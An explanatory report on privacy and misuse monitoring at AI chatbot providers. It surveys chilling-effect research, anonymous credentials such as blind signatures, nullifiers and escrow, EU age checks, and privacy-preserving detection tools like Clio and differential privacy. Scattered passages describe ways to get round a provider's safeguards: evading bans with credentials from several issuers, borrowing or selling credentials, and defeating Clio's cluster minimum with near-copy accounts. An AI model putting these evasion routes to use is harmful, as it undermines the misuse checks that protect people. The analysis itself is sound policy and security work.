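British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information and whether its responses could influence people's behaviour. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its practices and its interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

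The province, survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI in California, where the company lost its attempt to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret. The judge ordered their release on December 8, 2026, except for narrow redactions and conversations about weapons and explosives. She noted that no person or public body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the chats. The logs may help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's reviewers should have called the police, which they cannot do from the company's own summaries.

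## Whether people hold back when they know they are watched

Chatbot users who know that a company may store what they type, read it or report it to the police can protect themselves by leaving certain things out. This chilling effect can keep them from getting useful answers to lawful questions.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, describes two explanations for why people hold back. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer attributed it to fear of punishment combined with uncertainty about the law, because people who are unsure what is illegal tend to avoid some legal activity too. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, argued that people may hold back even if they don't expect prosecution, because they may worry that officials will label them as deviants or that the information will leak years later.

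Both explanations could apply to chatbots. A woman who has had a miscarriage in a US state that bans abortion may wonder whether a question about her symptoms could look like evidence of a crime. Since she can't be sure what a company's reviewers would report, she may decide not to ask.

Whether people hold back when they are watched is hard to measure, because questions they never send leave no record. Researchers can ask people directly, but people often express more concern about privacy than their behaviour suggests, a mismatch known as the "privacy paradox". Monitoring also tends to cover everyone, which leaves no unwatched group for comparison.

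### Before and after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA was collecting phone and internet data on a huge scale. Because the public learned of this suddenly, researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after.

Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney then fitted this equation to the totals:

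views in month t = a + b × t + c × D + d × m + error

Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly trend before the disclosures. D is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, so c measures any sudden jump or fall. The variable m is the number of months since the disclosures, so d measures any change in the trend.

Views fell immediately by about 995,000, or more than 30% of the May 2013 total. That figure includes the article on Hamas, which had very large peaks in views during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000 a month. With it, the trend did not change significantly. Penney had a good reason to exclude the article, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding it.

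Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month, so Penney compared several groups of articles.

| Articles | Fall in views in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concern | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security, such as government agencies | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

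These results support a chilling effect but leave its size uncertain. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 7 percentage points more than views of the domestic security articles and 24 points more than views of the infrastructure articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the next month's, the fall for domestic security shrank to 7%, while the fall for terrorism was still 25%.

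The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism, so some of the June fall may have been interest returning to normal. Penney's comparison groups don't rule this out, because a bombing would send fewer extra readers to articles about ports. Penney also acknowledges that readers may have found the same information elsewhere.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends data on 282 search terms in 11 countries, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. According to Penney, searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the Snowden disclosures. The data ended in mid-December 2013, so they could not show whether the change lasted longer than six months.

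Which sensitive searches fell varied by country. Priceonomics reports that users outside the US made fewer searches for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts", but Americans did not. Americans were apparently more likely to avoid subjects that might interest the government than subjects that might embarrass them. It is therefore risky to assume that people who avoid terrorism searches when watched would also avoid questions about sex or health.

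Some press coverage exaggerated the results. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* noted that public interest in the NSA had spiked and then quickly declined. Tucker replied in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, published by Wittes (2014). She agreed that there were many reasons to expect no effect on searches, including limited public interest, but said the study had tested this directly. People can lose interest in news about the NSA and still avoid certain searches, so Lawfare's figures don't contradict Tucker's.

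*The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Tucker, 2021) reviews later research and still describes the chilling effect as "meaningful". But these studies concern government surveillance that people had not known about. Chatbot companies disclose their monitoring in policies that many users never read, and people can't react to monitoring they don't know about.

### Experiments and surveys

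Researchers can avoid the problem of other news by reminding some people of surveillance and comparing them with others at the same time. Festic, Buchi and colleagues did this with a representative sample of Swiss internet users. Over six weeks, participants received 19 prompts with notifications and news articles on subjects such as politics, religion and health. For each prompt, the researchers randomly assigned whether a participant also received a cue intended to make them feel that someone was tracking their data. They conclude that this feeling caused self-censorship, which they describe as a "subtle" loss of autonomy. They found no evidence that the effect differed between social groups.

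People who approve of surveillance may censor themselves too. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq. Participants who considered surveillance necessary spoke up when they thought most people agreed with them, but kept quiet when they thought they were in the minority. The sample was small, and Stoycheff told Quartz that the question needed much more work.

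Other studies have found little or no effect. Penney cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online did not make people value their privacy more or vary their behaviour less. In another study Penney cites, people who had received humiliating messages online changed what they posted, but not how they managed their audience or what kinds of information they shared. Penney argues that the Wikipedia data show a longer-lasting reaction than such studies would lead us to expect. The studies may measure different things, because being embarrassed in front of other users is a different threat from being recorded in a government file.

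Surveys produce much larger numbers than the 5% fall in Google searches. Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) reports that, in a survey of hypothetical situations, 62% of respondents said government surveillance would make them somewhat or much less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people will do what they say they would.

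### What people keep from chatbots

There is little direct evidence on chatbots, and most of it concerns people's worries rather than their behaviour. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) randomly assigned 127 people in the US to one of two chatbots. One called itself a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation, and the other called itself a companion that would remember it. Both asked about hobbies in one session and loneliness in another.

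People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the chatbot that promised to forget, rating their comfort at 5.98 out of 7, compared with 5.53 for the other chatbot. This difference appeared only when the questions about loneliness came in the first session. People described themselves as about equally honest with both chatbots. They wrote an average of 84 words to the one that promised to forget and 71 to the other, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only about 64 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

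The two chatbots also had different personalities, so memory may not explain the whole result. Nobody told participants that staff might read their answers or that the answers were linked to a passport. The researchers logged both groups' answers but did not inspect them, so the stranger's promise changed how people felt but not what the researchers stored.

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer examples of changed behaviour. It draws on a survey of 245 people in Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviews with 36 people. Some wrote more politely because other users of the account could read their prompts. Others deleted conversations or opened separate free accounts for private questions. One decided against asking for a fortune reading based on a date of birth. The sample was not representative, and these people mostly worried about friends,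 relatives and colleagues reading their prompts. OpenAI can still see questions asked through a separate free account.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that women who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health questions worried about surveillance and prosecution. They often considered chatbots riskier than search engines or period-tracking apps. Yet they gave chatbots a lot of personal detail, partly to get tailored answers and partly because the chatbots kept asking follow-up questions. Shome (2024) found that 64% of participants were unwilling to discuss personal and emotional issues with a chatbot. Many people asked general questions instead, which protects their privacy but may get them less useful advice.

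In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), users of AI romantic partners said they feared the exposure of their conversations, including sexual ones. One feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". The interviews don't establish how many users stay silent because of such fears. Researchers seem to have paid less attention to users' legal questions, such as whether something they have already done was a crime.

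There is also plenty of evidence that people confide in chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), about a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo offers its own private chatbot. It ran the survey itself and did not weight the results, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026).

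*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that some respondents had discussed miscarriages and controversial political beliefs with AI. One respondent refused to say what they had confided because somebody would read the survey. Surveys about secrets can therefore miss the most careful people. These disclosures also don't rule out a chilling effect, since someone who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage may still avoid asking it about an abortion.

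Some people avoid chatbots altogether. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 51% said they never used chatbots. Of these non-users, 54% gave concern about the use of their personal information as a major reason, while only 3% gave fear of other people's judgement. The group concerned about personal information is more than a quarter of all US adults, but they may have had uses other than monitoring for misuse in mind. Many would probably stay away even without this concern, since 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason.

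### Whether visible safeguards increase trust

Monitoring could also make people more willing to use a chatbot. A parent may prefer a service that looks for threats, and a bank may feel safer with a supplier that tries to keep criminals out. If enough customers think this way, the added use could outweigh the use lost when others hold back.

There is little evidence so far that people hold back when they know they are watched. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 51.4% of non-users said they would not use chatbots even with a strong security guarantee. The rest may be open to persuasion, but a guarantee to protect customers' data is very different from a check on whether customers are a threat. An ID check also collects more of the personal information that non-users surveyed by Pew Research Center worry about.

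Cox and colleagues provide better evidence that people can accept record-keeping. When the conversation began with easy questions about hobbies, people rated their interest in continuing at 5.48 out of 7 if the chatbot promised to remember them, compared with 4.43 if it did not. But that chatbot offered to use its memory to get to know them, and users get no such obvious benefit from a log that a company keeps to detect misuse.

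Even if safeguards attracted more customers, some customers could still hold back on sensitive topics. Total use could rise entirely because of requests for recipes and computer code, while questions about addiction declined.

### Being named and being read

A company can verify customers' passports without storing their conversations, or read conversations without knowing customers' names. If one of these practices causes most of the self-censorship, the company could avoid much of the harm by dropping only that practice.

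Some evidence suggests that people hold back more when they can be identified. Penney's later survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, compared reactions to several hypothetical threats. The two with the strongest effects were government surveillance and legal notices addressed to the respondent personally. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people reveal more on social media when they are anonymous, especially about bad experiences. The users of AI partners also worried most about exposure to people who could recognise them, especially people they knew.

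Monitoring can make people hold back even without an identity check. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user of Google's Bard chatbot who advised others not to enter anything private because a notice said human reviewers processed conversations. In *I, Robot?* (2025), an author who used an AI-assisted speech device kept a diary while the device logged everything they said. Within two weeks, they were avoiding words they would normally have used. Their listeners already knew who they were, so the change came from the logging. This is one person's experience, but it covers ordinary conversation, which surveys rarely capture.

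This evidence doesn't show whether identifying people or storing their conversations makes them hold back more. The two effects probably reinforce each other, since a stored conversation is more dangerous to its writer when a name is attached. A good experiment would therefore vary them separately, by randomly assigning volunteers to versions of the same chatbot that require a name, store conversations, do both, or do neither.

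| | Staff may read flagged chats | Nobody can read the chats |
|---|---|---|
| User shows ID | Named and read | Named only |
| User needs no ID | Read only | Neither |

The notices would have to be true, and the experiment would have to run for several months in case people got used to the notices. Researchers should measure what people do, including whether they ask about health, law, sex or politics, how much detail they give, and whether they take those questions to another service. To avoid adding surveillance, software on each volunteer's device could count the topics and send the researchers only totals.

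The experiment would also need to be large. Suppose 20% of users would normally ask a sensitive question in a given month, and a notice reduces this to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,000 people with the notice and 6,000 without it. They could use the same 12,000 people to test both ID checks and human review, with 3,000 in each of the four groups. Testing whether the two reinforce each other would require considerably more people.

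## Proving eligibility without revealing a name

Anthropic needs to know that a customer is a genuine tester before it relaxes Claude's limits on security work. To enforce a ban, it needs to know that a new customer isn't someone it has already banned. Neither task strictly requires a name, but the current passport-and-selfie check collects one.

An anonymous credential lets a person prove cryptographically that they meet a condition without revealing who they are. Cryptographers first proposed the idea in the 1980s, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). An issuer, such as a government office or an ID company, checks each person once. The AI provider then learns only that an issuer it trusts has checked the customer.

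### Signing a number without seeing it

A blind signature works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The customer puts a slip of paper inside, and the issuer checks the customer's documents and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, which the customer later takes out and shows to the provider. The issuer has never seen the slip, so it can't tell which customer the slip came from.

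Computers do this with arithmetic on remainders. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power d and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, and the customer's slip carries the number 5:

1. The customer picks a random number, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 7, and the customer sends 7 to the issuer.
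2. The issuer checks the customer's documents and signs the 7. The remainder of 7⁷ is 28, which it sends back.
3. The customer divides 28 by the random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The customer later shows the provider 5 and 14. The provider calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the provider sees only 5 and 14. Because the customer chose the 2 at random and kept it secret, the two companies can't match the numbers even if they compare records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out d.

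Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens, can use blind signatures of this kind, according to *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The provider keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted and refuses repeats. Each token therefore works only once, so a customer needs 1,000 tokens to send 1,000 requests.

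### Proving that a signature exists

With a zero-knowledge proof, a customer can keep the signature private and prove only that they have one. Techdirt's *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026) describes the process. The customer's device first commits to the hidden information, which prevents the device from changing that information later. The provider's computer then sends unpredictable challenges, which the device can answer reliably only if the statement is true. If a cheater had a 50% chance of passing each challenge, the chance of passing 20 in a row would be less than one in a million. To save time, modern versions replace this exchange with a single message.

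Adler and colleagues sketch a system in which the issuer keeps a list of public keys, one for each person it has checked. Only that person knows the matching private key. They prove to the provider that they know a private key matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.

### Limits on people nobody can name

Adler and colleagues use this method for personhood credentials, which show only that someone is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. An issuer that relies on government IDs can record that an ID number has been used without recording which credential its holder received.

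A service also needs to recognise a person who comes back. The holder's device calculates a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, from the holder's secret and the name of the service. A person's tag is always the same at a given service but different at every other service. A provider can refuse to open a second account for the same tag, or any account for a tag it has banned.

A permanent tag could have kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter from opening a second ChatGPT account after her ban, without OpenAI holding her passport. But OpenAI would have had to require a credential from every user. Bans would also be easier to evade if the provider accepted several issuers, because someone with credentials from five of them could return four times. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can use the internet.

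If the issuer has deliberately kept no record of which credential belongs to whom, it can't tell which one to cancel when a credential is lost or stolen. Adler and colleagues suggest letting credentials expire quickly, so that a thief can't use one for long. But if renewal gives the holder a new secret, it also gives a banned user a new tag. To make bans last, the system has to carry the old secret over to the new credential.

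Nobody yet runs a personhood credential system for a major AI model. The largest related system that Adler and colleagues mention is Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind Worldcoin. Adler and colleagues say they don't endorse any particular system.

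### A researcher with 1,000 requests a day

Suppose Ana is a security researcher, and an AI provider allows each verified researcher 1,000 requests a day. An ID company checks her passport and professional certificates once and issues a credential to her laptop. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that would suit this. Its holder can use it a fixed number of times, and nobody can link those uses to each other or to its issuance.

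For each request, Ana's laptop could calculate a tag from her secret, the date and a number from 1 to 1,000. It would also prove, without revealing the number, that it had calculated the tag correctly. The provider would reject any tag it had already seen. Since Ana has only 1,000 possible tags for the day, her 1,001st request would have to repeat one. She would get 1,000 new tags at midnight, when the date changes.

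| | What they learn | What the credential hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| ID company | Ana's name, documents and profession, and when she got the credential | Whether, when and how often she uses it |
| AI provider | That a verified researcher sent each request, along with the prompt, the time and the IP address | Her name, and which other requests are hers |
| Both together | The names of all the researchers, and all their requests | Which researcher sent which request |

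This protection is weaker when fewer people hold the credential. If 400 researchers hold it, the two companies know only that a request came from one of 400 people. If only three do, the companies may be able to guess who sent it. They could also use timing to link Ana to a request, for example if she received her credential at 9:00 and the request arrived from a new IP address at 9:01. A dishonest ID company could sign each person's credential with a different key, so that every proof identified its holder. Ana's laptop can guard against this by checking that the company uses one published key for everybody.

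A provider that can't link requests to each other can't detect an attack split into harmless-looking ones. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an IETF draft for software that visits websites, accepts this limitation. It doesn't support lists of banned users or audits of a bot's behaviour, because controls that depend on knowing who is responsible are "incompatible with anonymous authentication".

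A permanent tag for each service is probably more realistic for powerful AI models. The provider could link all of Ana's requests and ban her, but it would know her only as a number. She would have somewhat less privacy than under the rate-limited design, because a year of linked prompts is much more likely to reveal who she is than one prompt.

The rate-limited tokens aren't a finished standard. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted the proposal in October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approves it before the group completes its final review, according to the document history of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. Engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, which could deploy it widely, wrote the cryptographic draft.

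### Deposits that a cheat gives away

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a way to pay for AI requests anonymously. A user deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. Each request then carries a zero-knowledge proof that the deposit can cover it.

Tickets numbered from zero stop the user from spending the same money twice. The user has a secret number, k, and calculates another secret number, a, for each ticket. The user's software also turns the message into a number, x, and sends the provider x and y, where:

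y = k + a × x

One such pair doesn't reveal k, because the equation has two unknowns. But suppose k is 7, a is 3, and the user spends the same ticket on two messages with x = 2 and x = 5. The provider receives y = 13 and y = 22. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 9 = 3a, so a is 3 and k must be 7. With k, the provider can claim the user's deposit. Users who spend each ticket only once remain anonymous.

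The cost of an AI reply depends on its length, so the user reserves a maximum price and gets a refund afterwards. Ticket i is valid if:

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

Here C is the maximum price per request, D is the deposit and R is the total of earlier refunds. With a $100 deposit, a maximum price of 50 cents and an actual cost of 20 cents per request, the user can send 498 requests before adding money. Without refunds, the deposit would cover only 200.

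Crapis and Buterin add another deposit to discourage misuse. If a user asks for help building a weapon, for example, the provider can have this deposit destroyed. The provider can't keep the money, so it gains nothing directly from a false accusation. A public record shows how often the provider destroys deposits, along with any evidence it chooses to post.

This removes the profit motive but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Since most flags for rare misuse are likely to be false, destroying a deposit after every flag would mostly fine innocent people, and some might not appeal for fear of revealing who they were. But a state intelligence service would hardly notice losing a few hundred dollars. The proposal also doesn't explain how the contract would find the right deposit when the request is designed not to reveal it.

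In a reply to the *ZK API Usage Credits* post, an engineer who used to work at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the provider sees how long each request and reply is and how quickly the model responds, and could use these patterns to work out which requests came from the same user. The engineer suggested selling replies in a few fixed sizes, which would make requests look more alike but raise costs by an estimated 20% to 40%. Another commenter noted that the deposit is public. Anyone watching the blockchain could see that a particular address had paid for private AI, and a currency exchange may know who owns that address.

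One developer has built a demonstration but left out the anonymous rate limits and penalties, partly because they would make the proofs slower to generate. Those are the features an AI provider would most need to control misuse.

### Europe's age-check app

The European Union is introducing an app that proves a person's age without giving their name. People could come to use it to access chatbots, because the proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). In the long term, the European Commission wants people to prove their age through the EU's digital identity wallets, which will also hold other official documents.

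The EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model* describes an app that lets users prove their age to websites. An issuer checks the user's age once, through a national electronic ID or through a passport and face match. It then sends the app a batch of 30 signed proofs, each showing only that the user is over a certain age, such as 18. The recommended maximum validity of a proof is three months. A website checks the signature against an EU list of approved issuers without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which websites the user visits.

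If the phone can generate a zero-knowledge proof, the app uses one. Otherwise it shows the website one of the 30 signed proofs and then deletes it. This fallback protects privacy less, because an issuer that secretly kept copies of the proofs could identify a user if the website shared the proof with it. The designers consider this risk low because issuers are subject to audits and privacy law.

The digital rights group EFF complained that the specification for the EU's age verification app made zero-knowledge proofs optional. The current design requires the app to prefer them, but the published software lagged behind. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken tomorrow* reports that only a demonstration version of the app could produce these proofs and that the EU's sample website software couldn't accept them.

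Yivi also found a more basic weakness. The app checked the passport on the user's phone and sent the issuer the result, so the issuer couldn't confirm that the check had taken place. An issuer can verify the passport's digital signature itself, but it then sees the user's name and document number. Yivi has a commercial interest in the comparison because it makes a rival app that uses the second method, but hiding the passport from the issuer does make fraud easier.

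The EU's designers answer that the published code is a reference version and isn't ready for public use. Countries that adopt it have to add their own passport authentication and face-matching services. This is a fair reply to people who judge the whole design by its sample code, but the design still leaves much of the security to national governments and their contractors.

Mistakes in the phone app can also expose the data that the cryptography is meant to protect. The security analyst Paul Moore found that the published app saved face images from identity documents without encryption, according to CyberInsider's *EU's official age verification app found exposing sensitive user data*. The app deleted the images only if the check succeeded.

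Daly Barnett of EFF warns in the Techdirt article that an issuer could track every use of a credential. That is possible in systems that contact the issuer at each login, but the EU app doesn't do this. Barnett's concern about power is harder to answer, because a government could press an issuer to cut someone off. If proofs last three months, the issuer would only have to refuse to renew them.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The median price of an online age check is 7 euro cents (Rijo, 2026, *Commission study puts the median cost of an age check at 7 euro cents*). At that price, checking a million users would cost €70,000. Checking security researchers would cost more per person, because somebody has to assess their qualifications. Rijo also reports that few EU countries offered the app in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works in daily use.

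A cheap check that reveals little is easier to demand everywhere. *EU-Kommission spielt Gefahren für Grundrechte herunter* (Meineck, 2026), a German analysis of the European Commission's case for the KIDS Act, argues that the Commission plays down the dangers to fundamental rights and ignores less intrusive alternatives. Even if each check is private, people who can't get a credential lose access to every service that requires one. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document.

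### Borrowed credentials and recognisable prompts

As Kolas points out, zero-knowledge systems still need somebody to check documents at the start, and that checker may keep copies that thieves can steal. The EU's designers tell issuers to delete document images as soon as they issue the proofs. If issuers obey, a thief would find far less than in a company's permanent store of passports, but users can't easily confirm that the images have been deleted.

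People can also lend or sell credentials. The EU's designers describe an "attestation as a service" business that pays adults to pass the check for other people's phones. They can't prevent this entirely, but limiting how many batches each person gets and requiring a new check every three months can make it expensive. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if services let people verify unlimited accounts with one credential.

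People can lend or sell anonymous credentials, but they also resell accounts verified by ordinary ID checks. Anonymity removes part of the deterrent, because someone who lends a passport to a criminal may be investigated by the police, while someone who lends an anonymous credential risks only losing access. This may not matter much for mass copying of a model, because a company would still have to recruit thousands of people. It matters more for cyberattacks, where one credential borrowed from a researcher may be enough.

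A user's prompts may identify them even when the credential does not. A prompt without personal details may still have a recognisable writing style. One reply to Crapis and Buterin cites research that matches texts to authors among tens of thousands of candidates. Each new message in a chat is also normally sent with the earlier ones, so a provider can connect them without any tag. The reply's author argues that hiding who paid and hiding what they wrote are separate problems that need separate tools. That is reasonable, but a user told that a service is "anonymous" may not realise that it solves only one of these problems.

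### Identity in escrow

If a user plans an attack, investigators can't identify them from an anonymous credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with AI agents. Someone harmed by an agent can't sue its owner without knowing who the owner is, and a personhood credential alone doesn't reveal the owner's identity.

One option is identity escrow, in which the user's device encrypts the user's name so that only an independent key holder can read it, then sends the encrypted name to the provider to store. A zero-knowledge proof shows that it is the same name the issuer checked, so the user can't submit a false one. If a court approves a request, the key holder decrypts the name and gives it to investigators. The designers can also divide the key among, say, five organisations and require any three to cooperate, so that one corrupt or hacked organisation can't decrypt names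 alone.

With escrow, a provider could report a credible threat and let a court decide whether police should learn the user's name. A thief who broke into the provider's systems would find conversations without verified names. Escrow is a substantial improvement on storing passports, and it keeps more of the deterrent against lending credentials.

But people still have to decide what counts as a good reason to open a record. A court could serve the same order on three key holders in the same country, and a later government could widen the conditions. Thieves who obtained enough of the key could put names to years of stored conversations at once. Escrow also fails to meet Adler and colleagues' requirement that a personhood credential remain untraceable even if issuers and providers work together.

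Escrow is therefore easier to justify for a few hundred people who want help writing exploits than for everyone who uses a chatbot. A verified security researcher already gives Anthropic a name, so sealing that name in escrow would give the researcher more privacy. Escrow could reduce privacy for someone who can now open a free account under an invented name, because it would create a way to identify them that an ordinary account may not provide.

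## Detecting misuse without staff reading conversations

An anonymous credential hides a customer's name, but the provider can still read the prompts. Four techniques let software look for misuse without showing the text to the provider's staff.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | The individual conversations behind summaries of large groups | The provider's analysts | The provider, which still holds the text, and the software that writes the summaries |
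| Customer-held logs | Stored prompts and replies | The provider's staff | The provider's detection software, and anyone the customer allows to read the logs |
| Confidential computing | Text while a model processes it | The machine's operator | The chip's manufacturer and the program running on the chip |
| Encrypted computation | Text at every stage of processing | Everyone without the key | The encryption and the software on the user's own device |

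### Summaries of large groups

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having employees read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude extracts features of each conversation, such as the language and a short summary of the task. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
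3. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. The system discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A Claude model then checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.

An analyst might learn that 2,000 people asked about the side effects of a particular drug, but not that one of them teaches at a school in Leeds.

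To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort because people change the subject and ask vague questions.

The researchers also had a language model look for private information at each stage, and it found less as the text moved through them. But a model checking another model's work may miss the same clues. An attacker who knows part of someone's conversation could also get around the minimum cluster size by opening several accounts and filling them with near-copies, so that the cluster containing the real conversation meets the minimum.

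Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, it uncovered a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but the coordination did, so Anthropic traced the cluster back to particular accounts and removed them. Investigators can use aggregate analysis to decide where to look, but they have to undo some of its privacy protection before they can act.

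The same method can reveal a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic found that its classifiers had mistaken fights in Dungeons & Dragons games for real threats. Anthropic can correct such an error for thousands of players at once, without staff reading each game.

### Why differential privacy protects offenders too

Clio's rules make leaks less likely but don't guarantee any limit on what can leak. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes, usually by adding random noise. If 240 people ask about a drug, the system might report 238 or 243, so nobody can reliably tell from the total whether a particular person was among them.

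In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

chance of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without your data

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, your data can make any result at most 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Google researchers, applies this guarantee to a system like Clio. The system adds noise when it forms clusters and when it chooses keywords for each one. A language model then writes each cluster's description from the keywords alone, so it can't repeat a striking detail from somebody's conversation. The noise makes descriptions less specific and tends to remove rare topics, which are often the ones safety staff most want to see.

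The guarantee also stops the system from singling out one offender. Suppose a system raises an alarm 0.1% of the time when a certain bomb-maker's conversations are not in the data. With ε = 1, adding those conversations can increase that chance to at most about 0.27%. To raise the alarm 90% of the time when they are included, the system would need an ε of at least 6.8. Honest users would then have very weak protection, because one person's data could make a result 900 times as likely.

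The limit is looser for groups. When ε is 1, seven people acting together can make a result up to e⁷ (about 1,100) times as likely, so the guarantee no longer rules out detecting them reliably. A differentially private system could therefore detect a spam campaign with hundreds of accounts, but not one person planning an attack. This makes it well suited to publishing statistics about misuse but poorly suited to deciding whose account to investigate.

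### Why businesses objected to Anthropic's logs

Customer-held logs are meant for cases where someone has to find the offender. Anthropic developed its version after business customers objected to the 30-day retention rule for its strongest models.

Many of these customers accepted the security argument for keeping logs. But they told Anthropic that trusting another company with their data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Some also handle privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information, with strict rules about who may see it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they objected to who would do the review, not to the review itself.

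*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the new model, Claude Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. The same article reports that Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, so it could keep a wrongly flagged business's data long after the 30 days end.

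Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as backing away from the data retention requirement under pressure from businesses. Most of the customers consulted were large organisations, so the design may suit a bank with its own security department better than a ten-person firm.

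### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank's programmers use Claude to maintain its payment software. Claude's ordinary classifiers still check each request. The prompts and replies then go to storage that the bank controls, such as its Amazon cloud account, where they are encrypted with the bank's own keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.

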